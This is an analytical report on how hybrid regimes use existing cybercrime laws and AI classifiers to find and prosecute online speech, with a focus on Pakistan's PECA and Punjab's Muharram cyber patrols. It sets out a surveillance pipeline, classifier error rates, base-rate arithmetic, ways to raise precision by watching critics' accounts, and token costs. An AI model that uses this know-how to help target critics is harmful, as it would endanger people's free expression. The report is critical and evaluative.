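# How hybrid regimes use AI to monitor speech under existing cybercrime laws

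## Hybrid regimes and their cybercrime laws

A hybrid regime is a state that holds real elections but skews them through its control of the courts, the media or the police. Most such states also have a cybercrime law, which covers offences committed with computers. These laws were first a response to hacking and online fraud, but many also punish speech, including false news, insults to officials, and offences against religion or morals. Police have to find such posts before anyone can prosecute them, and for a long time they did so by reading posts themselves or waiting for complaints. Software, and more recently AI models that process text and images, can search far more posts than police could read. A government that wants to use such software against its critics often needs no new law, because the offences already exist.

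Pakistan, Malaysia, Egypt, Turkey and Bangladesh have all prosecuted people for online speech under cybercrime laws. They vary in how undemocratic they are, and not everyone who rates governments would call all five hybrid.

### What makes a regime hybrid

The best-known account of hybrid regimes comes from the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who introduced the term "competitive authoritarianism" in the Journal of Democracy in 2002. In such a regime, people widely accept elections, parliaments and courts as the way to win and use power, but those in office break the rules so often that the country falls short of the minimum standard for democracy. That standard requires free and fair elections, votes for all adults, protection for speech and the press, and an elected government that is not controlled by an unelected body such as an army. The opposition competes at a disadvantage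 but occasionally wins.

The definition helps explain why law matters so much in these states. Rulers who draw legitimacy from elections and courts have a reason to go through them instead of simply closing a newspaper, as a ruler who needs neither could. Levitsky and Way observed that such rulers tend to harass critics by legal means, through tax offices and compliant judges, rather than with open bans. Prosecuting someone for a post fits this pattern because it involves a charge, a hearing and a verdict. *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, their 2020 update, describes new regimes of this type even in countries with strong democratic institutions.

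Two yearly ratings come close to this idea. The Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) scores 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10 on elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. A country with an average above 4 and up to 6 is a "hybrid regime", and one with a lower average is "authoritarian". The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 4,200 country experts, has no hybrid category. It divides democracies into liberal and electoral ones and autocracies into electoral and closed ones. The closest category to a hybrid regime is the electoral autocracy, which holds multiparty elections for the executive but has too little freedom of expression, freedom of association or electoral fairness to count as a democracy.

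| Country | EIU score and category, 2025 | V-Dem Institute category, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 7.11, flawed democracy | Electoral democracy, possibly electoral autocracy |
| Bangladesh | 4.27, hybrid regime | Closed autocracy (new in 2025) |
| Turkey | 4.26, hybrid regime | Electoral autocracy |
| Egypt | 2.79, authoritarian | Electoral autocracy |
| Pakistan | 2.44, authoritarian | Electoral autocracy |

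On the EIU's index, only Turkey and Bangladesh are hybrid regimes today. Egypt and Pakistan are authoritarian, and Malaysia is a flawed democracy. Pakistan fell out of the hybrid band when its score dropped from 4.13 in 2022 to 3.25 in 2023. Its 2025 score is its lowest since the index began, which the EIU attributes partly to the January 2025 amendment of the country's cybercrime law. Egypt has been in the authoritarian band in every edition except that of 2012, the year after the uprising against Hosni Mubarak.

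The two ratings disagree most sharply over Bangladesh, where an interim government took over after the 2024 uprising and governed through 2025 without being elected. The V-Dem Institute treats the absence of multiparty elections for the executive as a mark of a closed autocracy, which probably explains its downgrade of Bangladesh. EIU averages five categories, so the missing election counts for less. Both ratings cover 2025, before the 2026 election.

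The indexes also disagree about Pakistan. One ranks it last of the five countries, but the V-Dem Institute's liberal democracy index places it above Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh by a tenth of the world's countries. Relying on such small differences would be a mistake. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators write that the breakpoints between regime types are arbitrary and that countries in the same category may be quite dissimilar.

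This comparison of hybrid regimes includes Egypt and Pakistan mainly because they use the same legal machinery as the other countries. Both hold multiparty elections, and both handle speech cases through police files and criminal courts under statutes that resemble those of countries near them on the scale. Malaysia, by contrast, is included because its old speech offences remained in law after voters removed a long-ruling coalition in 2018. The wide range of regimes limits the comparison, because a check that works in Malaysia, such as a lost election or an independent judge, may not work at all in Egypt. A finding from one country therefore cannot simply be applied to the other.

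The same V-Dem commentary splits the index of electoral democracy into its parts and tracks their global averages over time. The recent decline began with freedom of expression and freedom of organisation, while the quality of elections, in the countries that still hold them, stayed roughly flat over the last decade. The commentary also cautions against overstating the decline, since the global average barely moved from 2024 to 2025. On average, governments have restricted what people may say without making elections much worse, and cybercrime laws are one way they do so.

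### How a cybercrime law comes to cover speech

A speech offence is a crime that consists of saying or publishing something, unlike fraud, which uses words to take someone's money. Nearly every country has some speech offences, such as threats and incitement to violence, so hybrid regimes are better distinguished by how loosely their laws define these offences, whom the offences protect, and who controls the police and judges who apply them.

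The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, which many national laws still follow, mostly covers illegal access to computers, interference with data, and computer fraud and forgery. Its content offences concern child sexual abuse material and copyright. The negotiators moved racist and xenophobic material into a separate protocol because some states, including the United States, could not accept such an offence on free-speech grounds. Governments that wanted their cybercrime laws to cover more speech did so through their own statutes, usually in one or more of three ways.

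Some hybrid regimes have created vaguely worded speech offences. Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA), as amended in 2025, punishes "false information" with up to three years in prison, and Article 25 of Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law punishes attacks on "family values". Neither phrase makes clear which posts are crimes. An ordinary offence has fixed elements that the prosecutor must prove and the accused can contest, but wording this loose lets police and prosecutors decide the elements case by case, and cautious people post less. It also affects automated monitoring, because whoever sets up the software must choose what it searches for, and the statute does little to limit that choice.

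Some governments keep an existing offence but raise the penalty when people commit it online. The clearest example, from outside the five countries, is the Philippines' Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, which took libel from the penal code and set the punishment one degree higher for libel through a computer. The maximum rose from a little over four years in prison to eight. The higher penalty applies even to a comment that six people read, although the usual defence of such provisions is that posts travel further and last longer than spoken remarks. In many legal systems, the maximum sentence also helps determine whether police may arrest without a warrant and whether the accused can get bail. Some governments don't need a separate law for online speech. Turkey, for example, prosecutes insults to its president under the ordinary penal code, both online and offline.

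The remaining route is through telecom operators and platforms, which cybercrime laws commonly require to keep user records for a set period and hand them over on request. Egypt's law sets the period at 180 days, and Pakistan's sets it at at least a year for traffic data, which show who connected to what and when, but not the content. These duties create no speech offence, and investigators of fraud or child abuse need the same records. But the records also make it possible to link an account or a post to a named person. An officer starts with a nickname, gets the internet address the account used from the platform, and asks the telecom company which subscriber had that address at that hour. Where buyers must show an identity card to get a SIM card, the company can name the subscriber. Without this step, the authorities could use vague offences and heavy penalties only against critics who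 post under their own names.

### Why a government may prefer an old law

An interior ministry that wants software to collect posts and flag the ones it dislikes could ask parliament for a law on AI surveillance, or it could buy the software from its budget and pass the results to an existing cybercrime unit. A new law would have to describe the system and set out who may use it and for what, which would imply that other uses are not allowed. It would also give opposition members, journalists and foreign governments a text to attack. The cybercrime unit already has offences to charge, officers and experienced prosecutors, and the courts have heard hundreds of similar cases. Using the unit requires no debate about surveillance, because the written law on surveillance stays the same.

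Conspicuous measures can provoke a backlash, as in Nepal, where the government banned 26 social media platforms in early September 2025. According to EIU, the ban set off nationwide protests by young people who were already angry about corruption and nepotism, security forces killed at least 19 protesters, and the prime minister had to resign. Prosecuting a few dozen people under a cybercrime law attracts far less attention, even if it considerably affects what others dare to write.

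If an existing law is too narrow, a government can amend it. In May 2025, Bangladesh's interim government amended the Anti-Terrorism Act so that it could ban political parties, and immediately suspended all activities of the Awami League, which had ruled until the uprising. That case concerned a party, not online posts, but it shows how quickly a government can adapt a law for a new purpose.

The argument that hybrid regimes use existing cybercrime laws to avoid debate has limits. Pakistan's government went to parliament in 2025 for a highly visible amendment that created a new social media regulator. Existing laws also constrain prosecutors, who need a complainant or a case file and some evidence, and a judge may ask how the police obtained it. The argument is weakest on motive, because outsiders can usually establish which statute appears on a charge sheet but rarely that a ministry chose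 it to avoid a debate. In most cases, they can only infer that motive from the law's convenience.

### Investigation and general monitoring

A cybercrime law normally gives the police power to investigate a suspected crime. Officers start with a suspicion about an event, an account or a person and then request particular data, and in a working system a judge can check whether the request matches the suspicion. In general monitoring, the state collects posts from everyone, or from everyone who uses a certain word, and searches them for offences, even though almost none of these people are suspected of anything. Speech monitoring, the systematic collection and sorting of online posts by or for the state, can take either form, and it matters a great deal which one a government has authority for.

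The Budapest Convention limits its procedural powers, from orders to preserve data to live interception, to specific criminal investigations or proceedings, and its explanatory report rules out using them for indiscriminate surveillance. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 similarly forbids member states to impose a general duty on platforms to monitor what their users post.

The Philippine Supreme Court applied the distinction in 2014, when it ruled on the same 2012 Act that had raised the penalty for libel. It upheld online libel as a crime for the original author of a post. It struck down a clause that let police collect traffic data in real time "with due cause", because the clause did not tie the collection to a particular crime and left officers to choose whose communications to follow. A court can therefore accept a speech offence and still reject the power to monitor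 for it, although governments often write as if accepting the offence settled the question of monitoring.

Police can fairly argue that they need no special permission to read posts that anyone may read. This seems right for one officer reading one post, but the argument weakens as the reading becomes systematic. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) that even public information can fall under the protection of private life once the authorities systematically collect it and store it in files. Turkey is the only one of the five countries within that court's jurisdiction. Monitoring software collects and stores posts in this way at low cost.

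It can still be hard to distinguish investigating a crime from monitoring speech. After a riot, police may search every post with a certain hashtag from one night. They suspect a crime but no particular person, and most of the posts will be innocent. A useful test is whether the suspicion existed before the collection began and limited it. A search limited to one night and one event more or less passes this test, but a permanent search for insults to the head of state fails it, regardless of which statute prosecutors later cite.

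That later charge also makes general monitoring hard to see from outside. Once a search finds a post, the officer can open an ordinary file on its author and use ordinary powers to get the name. The court receives the post, the suspect's name and the article of the cybercrime law the suspect is charged under. Unless someone asks, the file need not show whether a neighbour reported the post, an officer came across it while browsing, or a program picked it out of several million others.

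## How automated speech monitoring works and how often it errs

A post usually goes through six steps from collection to criminal charge. Someone collects it, filters it out of a larger set, classifies it as a possible offence, identifies the author, refers the case to the police and brings the charge. Three kinds of software can help. Keyword search finds posts that contain chosen words. A trained classifier learns from thousands of hand-labelled examples to assign a text or image to a category, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, can do the same sorting from a written instruction.

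Police rarely publish accuracy figures for their systems, so estimates of error rates have to come from academic tests on similar tasks.

### From post to charge

Monitoring software can only sort posts that someone has collected. Many platforms offer an official interface through which programs can download public posts in bulk. Where the interface is closed or expensive, monitors can copy web pages automatically or buy data from companies that do. Collecting posts takes few people. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, a study of sexism in three Arabic dialects, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) used YouTube's free interface to gather 77,603 comments under 68 videos in the summer of 2026. They found the videos with 32 search terms on subjects such as divorce, women's work and harassment. Monitors find posts mainly by keyword search, but a classifier can help pick which accounts to follow continuously,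 and an LLM can add slang, nicknames and new spellings to the search terms. Monitors cannot see closed groups and private messages unless an officer joins the group, a member passes on screenshots or the police get hold of a phone.

Filtering throws out most of what the monitors collected. A keyword list takes little computing power, and anyone can see why a post matched it, but some languages suit it badly. Pakistanis often write Urdu in Latin letters, known as Roman Urdu, which has no standard spelling. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (Zubair, 2025), a master's thesis from Lahore, gives several common spellings of the word for "good" and notes that *badal* can mean either "cloud" or "change". In the posts behind *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), a set of tests for Turkish language models, harmless remarks often include curse words, and hateful remarks may contain no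 insult. Bazaid and Zubiaga avoided keyword filtering because it mostly catches explicit abuse. They ran all their comments through Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM, with a short definition of sexism in Arabic, and it flagged 16.8% of them. A trained classifier can also filter, and it is good at routine jobs such as removing spam, duplicates and posts in the wrong language.

Classification puts a label on each remaining post. Keyword search does this poorly, since a journalist who quotes an insult uses the same words as the person who made it. A trained classifier uses the whole sentence to score a post, and its operator chooses the score above which a post is flagged. But someone first has to label examples to train it, and repeat some of that work when the law or the topic changes. With an LLM, an officer can paste in the text of an offence, describe the posts to look for, and change the description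 the next day. The LLM can also return a short justification with each label. For a government with vaguely defined offences, probably the biggest practical change LLMs have brought is that a new target no longer requires a new dataset.

Investigators usually identify the person behind an account through platform and telecom records, but software can shorten the search. A keyword search may find the same nickname on another site, or a phone number in an old advertisement there. Trained models can match faces in photographs or compare writing styles, and an LLM can search years of someone's posts for clues to their town, employer or school. Even when a post has been classified correctly, this step can identify the wrong person. Several people may share a connection, a relative may have registered the SIM card, and mobile operators often put many subscribers behind one internet address, so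 a records request that gives the wrong minute can lead to the wrong household.

In the referral, an analyst turns the post and the user's name into a file for investigators. A keyword system can add the matching words, a classifier can add its score, and an LLM can translate the post, summarise the account and suggest which article of the law applies. This saves work, but an officer may see a conclusion before seeing the post. The referral is the last point at which a person could easily catch a mistake, if they have time to open the original thread.

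Prosecutors and judges decide on the charge, and software does little at this stage beyond drafting. Many speech offences require proof of intent, which no classifier can establish. By then, the police may already have seized a wrongly flagged person's phone or questioned them for a day, and dropping the case doesn't undo that harm.

### What the tests found

The two most important measures are precision, the share of flagged posts that belong to the category sought, and recall, the share of all posts in that category that the software finds. A program that flags every post has perfect recall but very low precision.

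Zubair tested several existing language models on Roman Urdu comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, and fine-tuned them by training them further on part of a collection of about 72,800 comments. The best model, Mistral 7B, found 2,325 of the 2,582 toxic comments in the test set and wrongly flagged 264 of the 11,973 others. Fine-tuning raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.56 to 0.94. The training took three to seven hours per model on one rented chip, which a national police unit could easily afford.

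For Urdu, *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports results for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger Chinese-made model. The model flagged 860 of 1,088 hateful posts, but also 159 of 951 harmless ones (17%).

*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) had annotators write 24,051 prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects, covering hate speech, fraud, bullying, self-harm and other harms, and held back 4,810 for testing. MARBERTv2, a small model pretrained on about a billion Arabic tweets, did far better after fine-tuning than four LLMs given only instructions and a few examples. Its precision and recall were 0.95 and 0.97 for Egyptian Arabic, but 0.83 and 0.87 for Moroccan. A much simpler program that only weighs words and strings of letters came close to MARBERTv2 overall, which suggests that the prompts contained many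 telltale words. Real posts are probably harder to classify, because the people writing them may be hiding what they mean.

*SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) tested how well small Turkish classifiers and LLMs detect hate speech when writers use sarcasm. The test used 479 entries about Greeks, Jews and refugees from Ekşi Sözlük, a large Turkish discussion site. Three native speakers labeled each entry for hate speech and for sarcasm. The models did fairly well on entries without sarcasm. On sarcastic entries, the small classifiers missed most of the hate speech, while the LLMs found most of it but also flagged a lot of harmless sarcasm, often political criticism.

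| Test | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Urdu, 14,555 comments (Zubair) | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Urdu, 2,039 posts (*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*) | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Arabic, 4,810 prompts (Zaghouani and colleagues) | MARBERTv2, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Arabic, the same prompts | Four small LLMs, instructions and examples | 0.72–0.76 | 0.68–0.78 |
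| Turkish, 278 plain entries (Metin and Keküllüoğlu) | BERTurk, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Turkish, the same plain entries | GPT-4.1, instructions only | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Turkish, 201 sarcastic entries | BERTurk, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Turkish, the same sarcastic entries | GPT-4.1, instructions only | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The Arabic figures average the scores for harmful and harmless prompts, while the others concern only the hateful or toxic class, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The sarcasm result is the most relevant to speech monitoring because mockery is a common way to criticise a government where open criticism is risky. GPT-4.1 flagged 59 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries, as calculated from the published scores, and a system with this weakness would flag a lot of such mockery. The rate of false flags should be lower for ordinary posts, however, because the researchers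 took the entries from threads they chose as likely to contain hostility.

Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, gave five LLMs the same posts in the original Urdu and in English translation. Depending on the model, between 15.9% and 31.6% of the posts received a different label in the two versions. Between 2.4% and 9.9% of the posts that the models flagged as harmful in English were labelled normal in Urdu. The study measures consistency rather than accuracy, since either label could be wrong. But it does show that translating posts before classifying them, as a police contractor might do for convenience, would change who gets flagged.

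Some of these models are old, and newer ones do better on many tasks, but the gain on this one looks modest. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's test, GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, scored 0.80 on F1 averaged over the sexist and non-sexist classes. A small Arabic classifier they had fine-tuned on a few thousand comments scored 0.77.

### Ten million posts a day

A classifier that scores well on a test set can perform very poorly in use, because illegal posts are rare in the real stream. Suppose a monitoring unit collects 10 million posts a day, of which 1,000 break the law. If its classifier catches 90% of the unlawful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones, it will flag 900 unlawful posts and 99,990 lawful ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged posts would be unlawful.

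It then flags 900 unlawful posts and 99,990 lawful ones, 100,890 in all. Only 0.9% of the flags are right. In general, if *p* is the share of posts that break the law, *r* the recall and *f* the share of lawful posts that the classifier wrongly flags,

precision = (*r* × *p*) / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first, even if *f* is small.

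Monitors can add a second model that checks only the flagged posts. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correctly flagged posts and 5% of the wrongly flagged ones.

| Stage | Unlawful posts | Lawful posts | Share unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second model | 810 | about 5,000 | 14% |

The improvement is large, but about six in seven of the remaining flags are wrong. The example also favors the software in two ways.

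The rate of false flags may be higher than 1%. Zubair's best model wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless comments. At that rate, the classifier would produce about 220,000 false flags a day and have a precision of 0.4%, meaning that only 0.4% of its flags would be correct. With the same error rates, the model had a precision of 90% in the thesis, where almost 18% of the test comments were toxic. The precision is lower here because harmful posts are much rarer.

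The other is the assumption that the two models err independently, so that the second model is no more likely to misjudge a post because the classifier misjudged it. Metin and Keküllüoğlu's results show why this is generous. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 59 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries and Llama 3.3 wrongly flagged 64. If their mistakes were unrelated, both models would have wrongly flagged about 35 of the same entries, but they shared 46. Llama therefore repeated 78% of GPT-4.1's false flags. If the second model in the example repeated that share of the classifier's mistakes, precision would stay at about 1%. Sarcasm is a hard case and the overlap on ordinary posts may be smaller, but models trained on much the same internet text probably make many of the same mistakes.

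Reviewing all 100,890 flags at one minute each would take about 210 officers working eight-hour shifts, so a competent unit would narrow them down. It could sort posts by score and open only the top few hundred, or raise the score at which a post is flagged. Either choice improves precision and lowers recall, but the lower recall hardly matters to an office that can handle only a few cases a day. About a dozen officers could check the 5,810 flags left after the second model, but these would still include 810 unlawful posts a day, or nearly 300,000 a year. No cybercrime unit could prosecute that many cases, so even with perfect software, officials would have to choose which offenders to prosecute, and they could easily do so on political grounds.

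The unit could also change *p* by watching only the accounts of known critics. If 1 in 100 of their posts breaks the law, the same classifier is right in 48% of its flags. A government can also raise precision by outlawing more speech. If it prohibits so much that 1 in 100 of all posts is unlawful, precision for the whole stream rises to 48% without any improvement in the software.

### What it costs

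Companies charge for LLMs by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. If each post has 100 tokens, 10 million posts a day come to a billion tokens. According to CostBench, a site that tracks AI model prices, OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna cost 10 cents per million input tokens in October 2026, and half that for jobs that can wait. Sorting a day's posts would therefore cost $100, or $50 at the lower rate. The model's answers cost 50 cents per million tokens, so answers of five tokens each would add $25 a day at the normal rate. The total at the normal rate would be about $46,000 a year.

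Other models give similar amounts. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed the slightly older GPT-5.6 Luna at 20 cents per million input tokens and GPT-5 nano at 5 cents, or $200 and $50 a day before the cost of output. GPT-4.1, the model in the Turkish sarcasm test, still cost $2 per million, or $2,000 a day. Using an expensive model only for the second check would cost little. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, checking the 100,890 flagged posts would cost about $100, but many times more if the model wrote out long reasoning for each post.

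The calculation leaves out the model's instructions and the fact that many models split Urdu or Arabic into more tokens than English. Sending 500 tokens of instructions with every post would multiply the input sixfold, although an operator can avoid most of this by sending 50 posts with each copy of the instructions. Even at several times the price, using a model would cost far less than paying people to read the posts. At ten seconds per post, they would need almost 28,000 hours a day, the work of about 3,500 full-time staff. A ministry can also run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own servers and outside the developer's rules. It would then pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens.

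*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. An earlier paper, *The Price of Progress* (2025), puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about $0.30 per question to score 75% on a hard science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004. Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, not the sorting of Urdu comments, and they warn against treating their figures as exact. They also find that the decline slows from about 75-fold a year when a performance level is new to under fivefold two years later. Speech classification isn't at the frontier of what AI can do, so the slower rate may be the better guide.

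By any of these figures, a government can now afford to run a model that classifies a large part of its citizens' public posts. Getting the posts may well cost more than classifying them, since some platforms charge heavily for bulk access. The staff who identify authors and build files will also cost more.

### Error and the vague offence

Everything above assumes that someone can tell whether a post breaks the law. Bazaid and Zubiaga's study shows that such judgments are unreliable even with a careful definition and no police involved. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled the final set of 6,731 comments, using guidelines that described eight types of sexism with examples. They disagreed on 34% of the comments. One Moroccan annotator found 33% of the comments sexist and another found 55%. Carelessness doesn't explain the gap, because every annotator got at least 95% right on hidden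 control items with clear answers.

Evaluations usually treat the majority label as the truth. A model that gives the same label as the one dissenting annotator then counts as wrong, although a third of the annotators chose that label. The models also erred more often on the contested comments. GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about the roles of men and women, even when its instructions included the annotators' own definition. The small classifiers instead missed politely worded sexism. The overall scores of the two were close, so a ministry that compared only those scores would not notice that its choice affects whether preachers and polite misogynists are flagged.

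An offence such as "false information" or an attack on "family values" is vaguer than the annotators' definition, and the people who apply it are not neutral. A classifier that a police unit trains on its own past cases reproduces the unit's past choices. If officers have always treated complaints about a minister as false information, a classifier that flags such complaints will score very well against their labels. The accuracy figure then measures agreement with the police, and a critic who thinks a flagged post is lawful has no agreed standard for calling the flag an error. Courts could set one, but only for the cases that reach them, and long after the system has processed millions of other posts.

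Automated speech monitoring can go wrong in two ways. The software may fail to follow its instructions, as when GPT-4.1 labels a harmless joke as hate speech. Better models will reduce these errors. The software may also follow its instructions perfectly when those instructions go beyond what the law prohibits, or when the law itself prohibits too much. A better model makes this second problem worse because it finds more of the people officials are targeting. Much of the public argument about monitoring concerns the first kind of error, and a government can answer it by buying a better product.

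Officials may also have little reason to mind false flags. The person flagged bears most of the harm, and a visit or a summons can frighten someone without ever producing a charge. Counts of accounts examined or referred, such as those Turkey's authorities publish, rise with false flags as well as true ones. False flags may even benefit the government by discouraging criticism. *Stop the Chill* (2026), an article by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares sentiment scoring of whole populations to a dragnet and argues that people who believe the state is watching may stop publishing critical opinions. It calls for a ban, and its examples come from American agencies, including a 2021 Postal Service program that tracked posts about protests against lockdowns and 5G. If monitoring discourages criticism in the United States, it should do so more strongly where a post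 can lead to prison. Erratic flags could strengthen the effect, since people who can't tell which remark will bring a summons have reason to avoid the whole subject. The effect depends on people knowing about the monitoring, so a government has a motive to announce a system whether or not it performs well.

This tolerance has a limit. False flags take up officers' time, prosecutors get tired of hopeless files, and an absurd arrest can embarrass a government that still has to win elections. These pressures push a unit to act on fewer flags, but they do much less to make it choose the legally sound ones. If a unit has far more flags than officers, it can keep the cases its superiors care about and drop the rest.

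## Pakistan: the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act

In Pakistan, the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), a federal agency whose officers have police powers, decides which speech cases to pursue under the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA). Parliament passed PECA in 2016 and amended it in January 2025. The province of Punjab runs its own social media patrols, and the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the telecom regulator, blocks online content. Pakistani police use AI to analyse camera footage and match faces, but it is much less clear whether they also use it to find posts.

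### The law of 2016

Pakistan was blocking websites a decade before it had a cybercrime law that covered the practice. Jasmine Hoti Azeem describes this history in a February 2026 assessment published by the National Commission for Human Rights, a statutory body. A 2006 executive order created a committee of ministries that told the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) which sites to block, at first for blasphemy and pornography and later for political speech. The Islamabad High Court halted the practice in 2014, after the digital rights group Bolo Bhi challenged it, and the government dissolved the committee a year later. PECA then put the blocking power into a statute.

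Much of *The Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, 2016* deals with hacking, forgery, fraud and child abuse material. The sections below matter most for political and religious speech, and the last dates from 2025.

| Section | What it punishes | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Glorifying a terrorist offence, a convicted terrorist or the activities of a banned group | 7 years | 10 million |
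| 10 | "Cyber terrorism": an offence under sections 6 to 9 with intent to spread fear, stir up hatred or help a banned group | 14 years | 50 million |
| 11 | Spreading information likely to advance interfaith, sectarian or racial hatred | 7 years | None stated |
| 20 | Publicly spreading information known to be false that intimidates a person or harms their reputation or privacy | 3 years | 1 million |
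| 26A | Spreading false or fake information likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest | 3 years | 2 million |

Section 10 covers more than its title suggests, because it applies to the speech offence in section 9 as well as to the attacks on critical computer systems in sections 6 to 8. Section 9 defines "glorification" to include any form of praise. A person who praises a banned organisation online therefore risks seven years in prison, or fourteen under section 10 if prosecutors show an intent to create a sense of insecurity "in the Government".

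Section 37 lets the regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), remove or block online information whenever it considers this necessary for the glory of Islam, the security of Pakistan, public order, decency or morality, or because of contempt of court or incitement to an offence. These grounds closely follow those on which Pakistan's constitution permits limits on free speech. But the constitution allows only "reasonable restrictions imposed by law", and section 37 lets the PTA judge each post without a prior court order. Anyone affected had 30 days to ask the PTA for a review and could then appeal to a High Court.

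The Act generally ties its investigative powers to particular cases. Officers need a court warrant to obtain stored messages or traffic data. For live interception, they must persuade a court that a specific investigation requires it, and the first order lasts at most seven days. The main exception is section 31, which lets an officer use a written notice to demand data at risk of deletion, but the officer must tell the court within 24 hours. Section 38 also frees service providers from any duty to monitor what users post.

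None of these safeguards applies to an officer who reads public posts. The Act treats access to anything open to the general public as authorised, and it sets no limit on how many posts the police may collect, how long they may keep them or what software they may run on them. Section 24 does, however, make it a crime to monitor another person's internet use in order to intimidate them.

### What the 2025 amendment added

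Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) records that the National Assembly received and passed the amendment on the same day, 23 January 2025, and the president signed it six days later. The amendment created an offence, an investigation agency and a regulator.

The *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) adds section 26A, which makes it an offence to intentionally spread information that one knows or has "reason to believe" is false or fake, and that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. A strict judge could make prosecutors prove each element, but the wording is weak in two places. "Reason to believe" is a lower bar than the knowledge of falsehood that section 20 requires, and "likely" allows a conviction without any actual panic. The law doesn't define "fake".

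The amendment also added sections 20 and 26A to a list of offences that already included child abuse material. This change is less conspicuous but probably matters as much in practice, because the agency can register a case for a listed offence without first going to a court, and bail is at a judge's discretion. Azeem records that the amendment also kept a wide definition of "complainant" that parliament had adopted in 2023. Previously, only an aggrieved person could complain. Now anyone with "substantial reasons to believe" that an offence has occurred can complain, so a stranger can start a case about an insult to a general.

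The NCCIA replaced the cybercrime wing of the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA) and took over its staff, cases and budget. The government appoints its director general for a single three-year term. Only its officers may investigate PECA offences, though the government can form joint teams with other police forces, and those teams may ask the intelligence agencies for help.

The government firmly controls the regulator, the Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority. The government appoints the chairperson and five of the other eight members, and the remaining three are the interior secretary and the heads of the broadcasting and telecom regulators. It can also issue binding directives on "matters of policy" and makes the final decision on what counts as policy. The authority can act on a complaint or on its own initiative, and it must decide complaints about false information within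 24 hours. In urgent cases the chairperson alone can order a block, which the other members must ratify within 48 hours.

The list of removable content is wider than the list of crimes. It covers posts "against the ideology of Pakistan", posts that the authority has sufficient reason to think fake, and "aspersions" against anyone, including judges, soldiers and members of parliament. An aspersion is false and harmful information that damages a person's reputation. Appeals go to a tribunal, whose three members the government also appoints, and from there to the Supreme Court. The act no longer provides for appeals to the High Court, which had stopped the old committee.

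The authority has been slow to start. The government formed it in March 2026 under Ayaz Shaukat, a former advocate general of Islamabad, and by April it was drafting its rules, according to ProPakistani's *Pakistan's New Social Media Authority Starts Work on Strict Rules*. In July it still had no budget, office, staff or tribunal, according to officials cited in Nasir's *Pakistan's New Social Media Regulator Still Has No Budget or Office* (2026). At the end of October the Interior Ministry appointed a new chairman, Syed Azfar Ali Nasir, according to Mahmood's *Azfar Ali Nasir appointed chairman of Pakistan's social media regulatory authority* (2026). Daily Pakistan's *Azfar Ali Nasir named New Chief of Social Media Protection* (2026) describes him as a barrister and a former minister in a caretaker government of Punjab. In November the government proposed that large platforms, streaming services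 and individual creators register with a regulator, a plan that worries independent journalists, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Social media registration plan raises journalism concerns*.

Blocking continued, but the delay left it unclear which body had the legal power to do it. The amendment lets the PTA carry on only "till the establishment" of the new authority. If the March 2026 appointments counted as its establishment, the power to block passed that month to a body with no staff to use it.

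### The Muharram patrols

Pakistan's best-documented speech monitoring takes place during Muharram, the first month of the Islamic year, when Shia Muslims mourn the Prophet's grandson Husayn. Their processions culminate on the tenth day, Ashura, and have repeatedly been attacked by militants. Punjab put more than 150,000 police on duty for the month in 2025, and its Home Department opened a "Cyber Patrolling and Quick Response Cell" at the end of June.

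The Express Tribune's *Govt launches 'cyber patrolling'* (2025) reports that the cell's staff, working with the province's public relations office and Information Technology Board, look for hate speech, false news and provocative content around the clock from the Home Department's control room. They pass what they find to the Special Branch, the intelligence wing of the provincial police, which asks the PTA to block it. By the launch, the cell had flagged 271 accounts to the PTA, and officials credited it with 17 arrests.

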